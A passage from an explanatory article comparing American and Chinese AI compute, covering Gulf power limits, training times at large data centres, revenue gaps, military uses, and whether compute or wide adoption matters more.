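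The Gulf also generates too little electricity to host most of the world's AI. Its countries generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, about a fifth of the American total. At Colossus 2's efficiency, Stargate UAE alone would use about 16 TWh a year, or 2% of the region's output. According to an April newsletter listed by Epoch AI, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, but could slow expansion and interrupt Gulf investment in AI. That interruption could also affect American sites that rely on Gulf money.

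### What a compute lead buys

The clearest benefit is the ability to train the largest models. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, the highest estimate for any model so far. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from American companies. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are recent, so the ranking could be incomplete.

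If each H100-equivalent does 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training uses 40% of that speed, the 1.1 million at Colossus 2 could train a model of Astra's size in about 25 days. Huawei's Horinger site would need about 11 months on the same assumptions, and probably longer in practice because its chips are less efficient at training.

More training compute doesn't bring a proportional lead in quality. The best American model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous website that relays figures from Stanford's AI Index. The comparison uses a leaderboard based on users' votes, so it may miss differences on long or difficult tasks. Even so, a customer choosing a chatbot would see a much smaller American lead than the sevenfold advantage in compute shown in the table of national shares.

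More compute also lets a country's AI companies serve more users without rationing access. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This revenue gap is close to the gap in compute. But revenue understates the use of Chinese AI, since anyone can download an open model and run it without paying the developer.

For military use, Phillips-Robins and colleagues emphasize control. A country that runs its own models at home can keep its data secret, and no foreign supplier can cut it off in a crisis. Total compute matters less, since 1% of the compute in China at the end of 2025 would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run many copies of a model for intelligence analysis or planning. A large national lead would help an army mainly if it produced a better model, or if a war required running AI at a much larger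 scale than in peacetime.

The same group argues that a clear democratic lead would also make AI safer, because developers in a close race are tempted to cut corners. They want democracies to gain relative to authoritarian states without speeding up the whole industry. That may be hard, since approving American and allied data centres faster increases the world's total compute, and China could respond by building faster too.

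### Total compute or wide adoption

People who think total compute matters most expect a lead to reinforce itself. A company with more chips can train a better model, earn more from it and use it to develop the next one. If AI does a growing share of AI research, a few months' head start could widen even when both countries' compute grows at the same rate. On this view, the United States should worry a great deal about a 2.6-month delay.

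Others think the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a contest that was once about who had the most compute or the better model, but now tests each country's economy and government. The United States is ahead in advanced models and compute, but China has many AI engineers and cheap models. A factory that uses a slightly weaker model throughout its operations may gain more than one that is still testing the best model in a single office.

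The disagreement depends partly on how fast organisations change. Suppose manufacturers need three years to redesign their work around AI. An American company that starts a year after its Chinese competitor could easily finish later, even if the United States is 26 months ahead in compute. If companies could instead hand whole jobs to an AI agent within weeks, the country with better models and more chips to run them would benefit almost immediately.

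Compute and adoption also limit each other. A country that wants AI agents in every business will need much more compute. Where data centres in China stand idle for lack of customers, low adoption is the limit.

The United States could waste part of its lead in a similar way. It has most of the world's AI chips, but a hospital gains nothing from those chips if it can't share patient records with a model or doesn't trust the model's answers.
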